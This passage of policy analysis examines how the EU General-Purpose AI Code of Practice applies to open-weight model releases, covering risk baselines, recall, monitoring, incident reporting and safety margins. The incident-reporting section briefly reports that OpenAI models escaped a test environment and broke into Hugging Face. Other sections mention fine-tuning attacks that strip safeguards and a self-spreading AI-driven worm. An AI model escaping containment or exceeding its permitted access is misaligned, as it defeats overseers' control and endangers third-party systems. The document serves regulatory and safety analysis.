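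Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's regular risk reports are meant to be candid about absolute risk even where a model adds little marginal risk. A signatory that relies on comparison could do the same in its Model Report, so that the AI Office sees both the absolute and the marginal risk.

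### Whether each release lowers the bar for the next

In the earlier example, a new model raised the yearly chance of an attack from 3% to 3.2%. If nine more companies each release a model that adds the same amount, the chance reaches 5%. All ten releases would pass a rule that lets each one add up to 0.5 percentage points to the risk from models already public. A rule that allows no more than 3 points above the original 1% would stop the sixth release.

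Critics call this gradual increase the "boiling frog" problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let absolute risk grow undetected across the industry. Williams and colleagues add that when companies measure themselves against competitors, the least responsible company can set the standard for the rest.

A fixed baseline also has a drawback. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that it could handicap a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. Society might then bear most of the risk anyway and lose the careful developer's product. This objection is serious when a company is deciding alone, but less so when a regulator can hold many companies to the same limit.

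Providers can't recall open weights, and people also draw opposite conclusions from this. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave more weight to comparison when it assessed gpt-oss because it would have few meaningful ways to intervene after release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes instead that open releases must not depend on comparisons with earlier open releases. The second view is more persuasive as a rule for acceptance, because an open-weight provider that gets a comparison wrong can't correct the mistake as a closed provider can, and has permanently raised the baseline for everyone else.

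OpenAI's comparison was cautious in one respect, because it fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse but not the rival models, which would tend to exaggerate its lead over them. Under Appendix 2, a signatory would still have to explain why even a small lead, like that of gpt-oss over DeepSeek R1 in biology, did not materially increase the risk.

Appendix 2 protects fairly well against gradual increases. A reference model released after July 2025 must have gone through the full assessment. A model assessed under the exemptions apparently has not, since the appendix refers to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process. It therefore probably can't serve as the reference for the next model unless the provider completes the missing parts. If each new model is 2 points better than the last, the provider might dismiss the first increase as minor, but by the fifth model it would have to defend a 10-point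 increase over the original reference.

Older models are a partial exception because they can serve as references without a full assessment. But this group cannot grow, and its models become less useful as references as newer models surpass them.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example after an incident gives reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The signatory then has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped for the newer model. This limits how long a bad comparison can justify exemptions, although copies of an open-weight model would keep circulating in the meantime.

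Commitment 6 has no equivalent protection. One reckless open release can end the security duties for every weaker model, and those duties do not return if the release later proves dangerous. The damage is limited because stealing a weaker model usually adds little to what an attacker can do with the open one, but an attacker might gain from combining the two models.

### How closely open models follow closed ones

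Estimates of the gap range from a few months to a year. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update, puts it at less than a year and shrinking. Casper and colleagues give 6 to 12 months, citing studies from 2024 and 2025, while Özcan and colleagues write that open models catch up in only a few months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the gap as considerably narrower than before. These estimates do not establish a precise figure for late 2026, and the gap in biology or hacking may differ from the general one.

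The gap between open-weight and closed models affects how many closed models are exempt from Commitment 6. If open-weight models trail by six months, a frontier closed model becomes inferior to a downloadable one roughly six months after its release, and its provider may then stop applying the Code's security measures to it. If the gap closed completely, even the newest closed models would soon be exempt.

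An open-weight model's marginal risk of misuse depends on what attackers can already obtain. A small gap between open and closed models can make an open release look safer than it is, because attackers can't use a closed model in the same way while its provider filters requests and bans accounts. The most capable open-weight model has no downloadable equal, so its provider has the weakest claim to a low marginal risk.

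Such a provider might reply that someone else will publish an equal model within months. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns against counting competitors' expected models in the baseline, since each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The provider's forecast could also be wrong, for instance if the competitor keeps its weights private.

An open-weight provider that trails the frontier has an advantage because it can learn from months of experience with similar closed models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that risks behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while a model at the frontier may have unfamiliar ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly reserves the most intensive testing and outside audits for open releases that exceed the closed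 frontier. But experience with a hosted model is less informative about what people will do without its safeguards, so it can't replace fine-tuning tests.

The legal definition of systemic risk also depends on the frontier. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter urged the Commission to make clear that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to that frontier. This limit would keep the rules focused on a few companies. But if the Commission applied it strictly, an open-weight model could fall outside the duties because closed models had moved further ahead, even though it could help an attacker as much as before.

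## Risks that change after the weights are public

A provider decides whether to publish a model based on what people could do with it at the time. Published weights stay the same, but better software tools, cheaper computing power and new fine-tuning methods can make them more dangerous. The Code therefore requires signatories to keep monitoring their models, update their assessments and take corrective steps if the risks become unacceptable, all of which are harder when others hold copies of the weights.

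### What a provider can still take back

When a model's risks are no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary". The European Commission's chapter does not define withdrawal or recall. In EU product law, withdrawal usually means stopping further supply, and recall means getting back or disabling products that customers already have.

| Step | People who do not have the model yet | People who already have a copy |
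|---|---|---|
| Change the licence | Get later versions under the new terms | Usually keep the old terms |
| Withdraw the model | Cannot get it from the provider, but may find it elsewhere | Notice no difference |
| Recall the model | Same as for withdrawal | Can delete it if they choose to |

The chapter mentions adjusting licences as a way to restrict a model. This works for a hosted model because the provider can close the accounts of people who break the new terms. It does little for a model with open weights, even if the licence was strict from the start. Özcan and colleagues note that people allegedly used Meta's models for military applications even though the licence prohibited military uses.

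Withdrawal does more, because it stops people who would have downloaded the model out of curiosity and gives other websites a reason to remove their copies. A recall notice can also lead a hospital or bank to switch to a safer version, but someone planning an attack will ignore it.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission has been able to order providers to recall models since August 2026. But once a model's weights are public, neither the Commission nor the provider can delete copies that unknown people have downloaded.

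### Monitoring without seeing the users

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model after release and gives eleven examples of how to do it. Most of them don't depend on access to users' conversations.

| Method in Measure 3.5 | With published weights |
|---|---|
| User feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms | Work if people choose to report |
| Bug bounties, public evaluations and leaderboards | Work well, because anyone can test the actual weights |
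| Dialogue with affected groups, support for outside research | Work |
| Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Works for what people do in public |
| Collecting information about breaches of use restrictions | Works only for breaches that come to light |
| Logging and analysing inputs and outputs | Mostly needs a hosted service |
| Monitoring hidden reasoning | Applies to closed models, according to the text |

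The methods that still work are good at showing what a model can do. Developers usually share new tools and "uncensored" versions openly, so a provider that watches the main repositories should find them quickly. It can then test each tool on its own copy of the weights, which is identical to everyone else's.

They are much worse at showing what people do with the model. At a July 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss the Code with the AI Office, the Office presented ways to use real-world usage data in monitoring, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. An open-weight provider has such data only if it also hosts the model. In that case, Measure 3.5 requires it to monitor its own service, but the results could be misleading because people who want to hide what they are doing would probably use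 a downloaded copy.

Watermarks, hidden patterns in a model's output, might help trace text or images that turn up in public. Özcan and colleagues hope that better tracing methods will eventually make it safer to release more capable models, but they accept that people can still get around the current ones.

The glossary defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the provider retires the model from the market. A provider that withdraws a dangerous open-weight model might therefore argue that it no longer has to monitor the model, even though copies are still in use. But the chapter requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which supports the opposite conclusion. Commitment 9, on serious incidents, also covers the "entire model lifecycle", which may continue after the last official download.

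### What publication gives outside evaluators

Measure 3.5 requires the provider to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The provider can grant access through an API, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights.

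Publishing the weights gives evaluators access to the released version, and normally to its reasoning too. They can run any test without the provider watching, but they need the hardware to do it. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, so it would need at least five AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If evaluators can't afford these, a provider could hardly call the access adequate.

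If a company publishes a model that refuses dangerous requests but keeps a helpful-only version for itself, evaluators don't have the version with the fewest safeguards. They could fine-tune the published model to remove the refusals, but they might do it less well than the company and so underestimate what the model can do. Nothing in Measure 3.5 suggests that publishing one version satisfies the duty for another.

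A provider could close this gap by letting selected evaluators use the helpful-only version through an interface or on the company's premises. Publishing that version would also close the gap, but it would be a poor way to protect the public. The measure lets the provider set different selection criteria and security rules for each version.

Evaluators also need legal protection. A signatory may not retaliate against them for testing a model or publishing their findings, as long as they meet conditions such as not creating a significant risk to public safety. The signatory normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, wants future versions of the Code to include stronger protections for evaluators and more detailed guidance on outside testing after release.

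### When the Model Report needs an update

Measure 7.6 requires an update when a signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The examples include:

- One of the conditions that the provider listed in advance has come true.
- The model's abilities have changed, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use.
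- People use the model in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Better testing methods suggest that the original assessment was wrong.

None of these requires the provider to have changed the model. A third party's fine-tuning method or software tool can be enough. The update also involves repeating the full risk assessment, except for parts that are still appropriate.

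A signatory that deliberately changes a model must finish updating its Model Report before releasing the change. The deadline is looser when the change comes from outside. The signatory should then finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. Once it approves the update, it has five business days to send it to the AI Office.

Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but a model is exempt if its abilities and the ways it can act have not changed. An open-weight provider would have a weak case for this exemption if the weights were the same but new tools had since appeared, because Measure 7.6 treats access to tools as a possible change.

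### Incidents on other people's machines

Commitment 9 covers harm that has already happened. It requires signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| Harm to which the model directly or indirectly led | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
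| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The provider must then update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

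The deadlines start when the signatory learns that its model was involved. A company that hosts its model can search its logs for the attacker's account, but an open-weight provider depends on other people to tell it. The provider cannot just wait for reports, because Measure 9.1 requires signatories to check sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and companies that build on the model how to report incidents.

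A provider may be unable to tell whether its model was involved in an incident. Identifying the model should be easy if police seize a computer with the weights on it, but if they have only a persuasive message or a piece of malicious code, any of a dozen models might have written it. A signatory must report if it suspects its model's involvement "with reasonable likelihood", but it could reasonably argue that this standard is not met when a dozen models are equally suspect.

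In its final report, the signatory must analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. These may be available only to the person who ran the model. The signatory need only provide information to the best of its knowledge, so an incomplete report does not necessarily breach the Code, but the AI Office may learn little from it about how to prevent the next incident.

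There is also some doubt about what counts as a serious incident. The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, concerns an incident or malfunction of an "AI system", whereas Article 55 applies to models. Unlike the chapter, the definition does not list cybersecurity breaches separately, and the chapter's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. A cyberattack that seriously damages property would fit both texts, but it is less clear whether one that only exposes private messages would. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) does not help, because it covers high-risk systems and leaves out model providers' duty.

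Recent incidents at closed laboratories show that reporting is uncertain even when the provider has all the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI told the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident, known as RubyGems, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. The Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the provider has to report it.

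GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. It adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation. Independent reporting matters even more for open-weight models, because there may be no company with logs to disclose.

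### A tool that appears a year later

Suppose a company's Framework sets a limit of 60 out of 100 hacking tasks. Before release, its testers fine-tune the model as an attacker would, and it completes 45. The company adds a safety margin of 10 and publishes the weights because the total, 55, is below the limit.

A year later, a programmer releases a free tool that lets several copies of a model divide up an attack and check each other's work. An outside researcher combines the tool with the company's model and reports a score of 62.

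Because nobody has been harmed, the tool alone is not a serious incident, and the deadlines in Commitment 9 do not apply. But the researcher's result gives reasonable grounds to doubt the company's earlier justification, so the company must reassess the model. If the tests take 20 business days and the company uses all five days allowed for sending the approved update, the AI Office may wait five weeks for the new report, during which anyone can use the tool.

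The company shouldn't keep offering the download during those weeks. Measure 4.2 also applies when a signatory can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, and a credible score above the limit makes that likely. If the company's tests confirm the score of 62, adding the margin gives 72, and the company has to withdraw the model.

Suppose people downloaded the model 400,000 times in its first year and now download it 2,000 times a week. Withdrawing it would not affect the copies people already have, but it could prevent about 100,000 downloads over the following year, or fewer if other websites keep sharing the model.

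The company can still help by adding filters to its own hosted service, publishing a safer successor, asking platforms to remove copies and warning the makers of vulnerable software. It could also ask the programmer to restrict the tool, but people will have copied that too. None of these steps lowers the score of 62 for someone who already has the weights and the tool.

The company might object that its own model adds little risk because the tool makes every open model better at hacking, but the model would still be over the limit. According to CADE, the AI Office has also told signatories that they should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Those clauses cover a related issue, which is how a provider responds to competitors' potentially unsafe systems.

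By withdrawing the model, the company has probably done what Measure 4.2 requires, because the measure makes acceptable risk a condition for proceeding and the company is no longer proceeding. A signatory can therefore comply with the Code while the risk from its model remains above the limit the signatory set.

### Allowing for irreversibility before release

A provider that can't correct a mistake later has to allow for it in the safety margin. A simple way to estimate the margin is

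margin = testing error + (yearly gain × years without correction).

The yearly gain is how much new tools and methods are likely to improve the model's score. The years without correction are the period in which the provider can't respond. Suppose the company allows 4 points for testing error and expects a gain of 12 points a year. If it hosts the model and retests it every three months, it needs a margin of

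4 + 12 × 0.25 = 7 points.

If it publishes the weights and expects them to remain useful to attackers for two years, it needs

4 + 12 × 2 = 28 points.

The model from the example scored 45. With the larger margin it would have scored 73, so the company would not have published it. Even if the hosted model had no working safeguards, its total would have been 52, under the limit of 60.

The formula is only a sketch. Progress may be uneven, and nobody knows exactly how long a model will stay useful.

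Some of the chapter's wording gives less support for a wider margin than it first appears to. Appendix 1 describes some risks as "difficult or impossible to reverse", but this refers to the harm, not to a release. Measure 4.2 covers future risks only if they will "soon" become unacceptable, and a provider could argue that a tool arriving a year later is too distant. The argument for a wider margin rests mainly on Measure 4.1, which sets no time limit on the improvements in a model's abilities that the margin has to cover. A recital on the precautionary principle, which concerns risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, also supports it.

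There is some evidence that the danger is real. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads from one computer to another) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The paper also reports that developers had deployed hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. With so many people building on existing models, a provider should expect its model to be used in some combinations that it did not test.

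In 2025, Özcan and colleagues had not seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They argue that this doesn't show the models are safe, because developers may recognise a dangerous level of ability only after release. Their argument is fair, but a provider can't justify an unlimited safety margin by pointing to tools that nobody has imagined yet. The provider needs a forecast it can explain, based for instance on how much its earlier models improved after release.

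Waiting can reduce the uncertainty. If the company in the example had hosted its model for a year before deciding whether to publish the weights, it would have seen the tool in time.

### Openness as a defence

Supporters of open models can reply that a wide margin has a drawback, because publishing weights also helps defenders. A power company can use an open model to look for flaws in its own software without sending the code to anyone else. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings and test it in ways that a hosted service would not allow. If they find a problem, other developers can avoid it.

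The evidence is strongest for outside scrutiny. Hossain and colleagues, for example, needed the models' weights to run their fine-tuning attacks. The Toronto worm also counts somewhat in favour of openness, because academics publicly warned defenders. Özcan and colleagues describe another example, Guardian, a security tool that scans models for hidden backdoors and other flaws. Its integration with Hugging Face has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of open-source models.

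These examples show that openness helps people find problems, but not that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Özcan and colleagues say only that developers may be motivated by a belief that public scrutiny finds safety issues more thoroughly than internal testing does. Scrutiny also can't repair copies people have already downloaded, so it mainly benefits later models and users who install updates.

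A provider can still use the defensive argument when determining whether systemic risk is acceptable. The chapter lists the "offence-defence balance" among the possible sources of systemic risk. If the provider can show that open access would help software companies fix flaws before attackers find them, it may lower its estimate of the probability of harm. General benefits, such as cheaper research or more competition, do not reduce the risk in this way.

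The strength of the argument depends on the risk. In cybersecurity, one software fix can protect millions of computers, although many owners install updates late. In biology, defence is slower because developing a new vaccine takes months at best, and producing and distributing it takes more time. For harmful manipulation, it is unclear what the equivalent of a software update would be.

Defenders also don't always need the weights to be public. A provider can give security teams early access and publish the model once those teams have fixed the most serious flaws. This gives defenders a head start while the provider can still decide not to publish. Some defenders will be left out, especially small organisations that the provider doesn't think to invite, and those left out have the best case for a full release.

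## What signing the Code offers a provider

Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that signs agrees to test its models extensively, justify each release in writing and monitor models it may no longer control. In return, it gets a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, and some goodwill from the office that supervises it.

### A way to demonstrate compliance

Until harmonised standards exist, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act let a provider rely on a code of practice to show that it meets its duties. Article 56 adds the condition that the AI Office and the AI Board consider the code adequate, and this Code meets that condition.

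According to the objectives of the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter, adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Even if a signatory defines its risk tiers, adds a safety margin and sends a complete Model Report before publishing a model's weights, the AI Office could still conclude that the safeguards were too easy to remove and that the company had therefore failed to mitigate systemic risk as Article 55 requires.

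A provider accused of breaching Article 55 despite following the Code would have a good defence, since the Commission itself accepted the Code as adequate. But the defence might fail, because the Court of Justice of the EU might read Article 55 more strictly than the Code's drafters did, and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models note that only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the Code a strong framework for demonstrating compliance that does not eliminate regulatory risk.

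### The stronger protection of harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. It offers more than the Code does, because a product that meets it has a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's FAQ on standards, public authorities then have to prove that the product breaks the rules. The presumption takes effect only once the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

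| | Code of Practice | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Helps a provider demonstrate compliance | Authorities presume compliance unless they can disprove it |
| Drafted by | Independent experts appointed by the AI Office | European standards bodies |
| Available for general-purpose models | Since 2025 | Not yet |

Article 40 of the Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the relevant obligations. A standard that did not address open weights would therefore give an open-weight provider little protection on its main concern. A standard with a specific test for resistance to fine-tuning would be very useful, because Measure 5.1 of the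 Code requires only that safeguards be "sufficiently robust".

The standards now in preparation are for high-risk AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures by the two main standards bodies to have them ready by the end of 2026. The bodies adopted the standard on quality management on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*.

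For now, the Code is the only officially recognised way for providers of general-purpose models to demonstrate compliance. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying work on standards for these models so that it can test the Code first. No standards are expected before August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under the guidelines, the Commission can write common specifications itself if it requests standards and they are late or inadequate.

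### Enforcement that follows the Code

In July 2025, the European Commission promised signatories of the Code "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden" (*AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). This is mainly because the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. According to the guidelines, signatories will also enjoy more trust because they are open about what they do to comply. Providers that do not sign can expect more requests for information.

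Predictability is probably the most useful of these benefits. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks without explaining how, whereas the Code specifies what a Model Report must contain and when the provider must send it. But precise commitments also make failures easier to spot. The AI Office can immediately see that a report is a week late, but it might argue with a provider for months about whether a risk was adequately mitigated.

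The Commission fines providers for infringing the Act, not for breaking the Code, so reporting later than the Code requires is not automatically an offence. A signatory that departs from the Code would presumably have to show in some other way that it met its duty under the Act.

Signing saves a provider the work of designing its own compliance system and persuading the AI Office that it is good enough, but a signatory still has a lot of paperwork. It must assess its Framework at least every 12 months, including any failures to follow the Framework. It must also keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release.

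### Smaller fines, perhaps

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to its guidelines, the Commission may treat Code commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets the amount, depending on the circumstances.

The guidelines refer to commitments that the provider has implemented, so signing alone should not lead to a reduction. They also don't indicate how large a reduction might be.

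The prospect of a reduced fine matters most to small companies, because the maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum of €600 million, or 3% of its turnover. A company with a turnover of €100 million faces a maximum of €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

### The good-faith year is over

Early signatories also received some temporary leniency. The European Commission stated in its Q&A on the Code that, for one year from 2 August 2025, the AI Office would not reproach signatories for violating the Act if they did not implement every commitment immediately. It would assume they were acting in good faith and help them comply. That year ended on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now fine both signatories and non-signatories.

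The law firm William Fry argued in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that this leniency could create a two-tier system, in which signatories were protected for a year and everyone else faced immediate legal risk. This criticism was only partly fair, because although the Act's duties applied to everyone from August 2025, the Commission could not enforce them against anyone for the first year.

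A provider that signs today has missed this benefit, although a signatory acting in good faith can still get extra time for its full Model Report.

### Signing one chapter, and leaving again

A provider can join at any time by submitting a form signed by a senior executive, and it can choose which chapters to sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it can rely on the Code for its systemic-risk duties. The European Commission notes that xAI has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by alternative adequate means.

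An open-weight provider might sign everything except the safety chapter to avoid the Code's acceptance determination. But it then couldn't rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, the hardest article to satisfy once the weights are public.

A signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's FAQ on signing. Withdrawal does not end its duties under the Act. A company that signed, published a model's weights and then withdrew would have to show by other means that it complies with the Act, including for that model.

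The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by mid-2027. It will then invite signatories to sign any updated version, which suggests that new text does not bind them automatically.

New guidance can affect signatories sooner. Under recital (i) of the safety chapter, they accept that the chapter is to be read in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. If the AI Office issued guidance on how robust an open-weight model's safeguards must be, a company that signed in 2025 would have to follow it without signing anything new. This creates uncertainty for open-weight providers, but guidance could also benefit them because the current text leaves so much open.

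The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) shows how detailed such interpretation can be. It analyses Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk, and provides a checklist. The commitment distinguishes between overseeing the risk, managing it, monitoring how others manage it, and assuring the board that the whole system works. A large company can satisfy the first measure partly by assigning the monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The executive who wants to publish a model's weights would then not be in charge of assessing its risks.

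An equally detailed report on Measures 4.1 and 5.1 would help open-weight providers more, because those measures determine whether they can publish at all.

### Easier terms for smaller firms

The chapter has lighter rules for small and medium-sized enterprises and for small mid-caps, which are companies slightly too large to count as medium-sized:

- They may put less detail in their Model Reports, to the extent that their size and capacity require it.
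- One board member, instead of a committee, may take the main responsibility for overseeing systemic risk.
- The board may review the company's risk management periodically, without an internal audit department.
- They may ask the AI Office for help with arranging outside evaluations and giving evaluators access after release.

A small company could plausibly need these rules. At the chip price assumed earlier ($2 an hour for 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations), reaching the systemic-risk threshold takes

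10^25 ÷ (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 7.1 million chip-hours,

or about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could afford that.

The rules reduce paperwork and staffing requirements for small companies but do not allow them to accept more risk. People can misuse a downloaded model just as easily if the company behind it has 30 employees. The help with outside evaluations may therefore be the most valuable item on the list, because a small company might otherwise struggle to find and support qualified testers before an irreversible release.

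### A seat in the Taskforce

Signatories also take part in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which aims to have the Code applied consistently. At the taskforce's July 2026 meeting, the AI Office told signatories to use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances, as CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports.

That matters to a company that hopes to justify an open release by pointing to a rival's. Outsiders can read a short summary of the meeting, but a signatory can ask what counts as exceptional and argue for a different answer. It can also raise questions the Code leaves unanswered, such as how large a safety margin an open-weight model needs.

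The companies in the Taskforce share an interest in lenient interpretations, and the people who would bear the risk are not members. How strict the interpretations are depends largely on whether the AI Office, as chair, is willing to disagree with the companies.

### The signatories that publish weights

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories besides xAI, many of which publish weights. Mistral AI, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere have published weights for some of their language models, and Black Forest Labs has for some of its image generators. Smaller European signatories such as Aleph Alpha, LINAGORA and Pleias have also published weights, and xAI has released the weights of older Grok models. The other 11 signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo.

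It is much harder to establish which of them has published the weights of a model with systemic risk. A company's signature is no guide, because providers without such a model may also sign the safety chapter. Training compute would be a better guide, but developers often keep it secret. For example, Mistral AI published the weights of Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, in 2024. By the usual estimate, the model would cross the threshold if its training data exceeded

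10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.23 × 10^11) ≈ 1.36 × 10^13 tokens,

or 13.6 trillion. That is a plausible amount for a large model of its time, but Mistral AI did not release the figure with the weights. The public list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to keep is the proper place to settle such questions.

### What an open-weight provider gets for its signature

For a provider that plans to publish weights, the main attraction of signing is that the provider knows which documents to write and the AI Office knows what to look for in them. The AI Office must also keep the documents confidential, which matters for an open-weight model because a thorough Model Report might describe the most effective way to fine-tune the model for misuse.

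The AI Office is short of staff to read providers' reports. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. A small team can probably read a report in a familiar format faster than one in a format the company designed itself. This is an argument for signing, although the team may still not finish reading before the weights are public.

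This timing makes signing less useful for open releases than for hosted ones, because an open-weight provider needs to hear any objection before release. The guidelines do encourage providers to cooperate informally with the AI Office while still training a model. An open-weight provider would be wise to present its release plans to the Office months in advance, which it can do without signing the Code.

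In exchange, the signatory must explain in writing why release is acceptable, and either side could use that document in a later dispute. If someone misuses the model, a careful report would be good evidence that the company was not negligent. A report that admits anyone can remove the safeguards and gives no other convincing reason to accept the risk would show that the company knew about the danger. Staying outside the Code would not fully protect the company, because it would still have to report its measures to the AI Office.

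Signing is most attractive to a provider that already has a strong case that its model's systemic risks are acceptable, for instance because the model stays below the provider's risk limits even after its own testers have fine-tuned it for misuse. Such a provider has already done most of the work the Code requires and can get credit for it by signing. A provider whose model exceeds those limits gains much less, because Measure 4.2 would require it to keep the weights private or find a safeguard that keeps working after release. It might prefer to stay outside the Code and argue that the Act allows more.

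### Is the Code still voluntary?

Critics doubt that signing is really optional. William Fry describes the final Code as close to a baseline for proving compliance, and Jones Day expects providers that follow neither the Code nor a comparable framework to face more complex work and closer scrutiny. The Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations" or extend those in the Act.

The Commission is right that a provider's legal duties come from Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, and that it may meet them by means other than the Code. The 2026 omnibus also ended the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the EU, which makes it harder to argue that the Code is turning into binding law.

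Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, infers from the AI Office's first requests for information that it expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The Act does not require anyone to comply with the chapters. But if the AI Office checks non-signatories against them point by point, a provider that declines to sign will do much the same work as a signatory, with less goodwill from the AI Office.

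Both positions can be correct if following the Code is enough to comply with the Act but is not the only way to do so. The Code can then be stricter than the Act in places without imposing anything, because nobody has to use it. For example, the Code requires outside evaluators to test most models before release, while Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not specify who must do it. A non-signatory with an excellent internal team should be able to argue that it meets the Act. The criticism would be justified if the AI Office rejected that argument merely because the Code requires outside evaluators.

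The Code provides less of a baseline for open-weight models than either side suggests, because it does not specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand or how wide the safety margin should be. A signatory and a non-signatory that want to publish similar open-weight models would both have to persuade the AI Office with their own tests and reasoning.

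## What open-weight providers outside the Code must show the AI Office

A provider that has not signed the Code has the same duties under the AI Act as one that has. It must persuade the AI Office that its own methods meet those duties, and it cannot rely on the Code, which the Commission has accepted as adequate. Meta and the large Chinese developers, which have published many of the best-known open-weight models, have not signed.

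### Meta and the Chinese developers

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Kroet (2025) reported its claims that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe is heading in the wrong direction. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote at the time that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. His claim that it goes beyond the Act has some basis, since the Code requires outside evaluators and Article 55 does not. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company outside the Code has only the few lines of Article 55 for guidance.

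Meta built its reputation in open AI with the Llama models, but it now hosts some models without publishing their weights. Nolan reported that Meta planned in August 2026 to release the weights of one of them, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta did sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content and is one of about 190 signatories, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the EU's rules.

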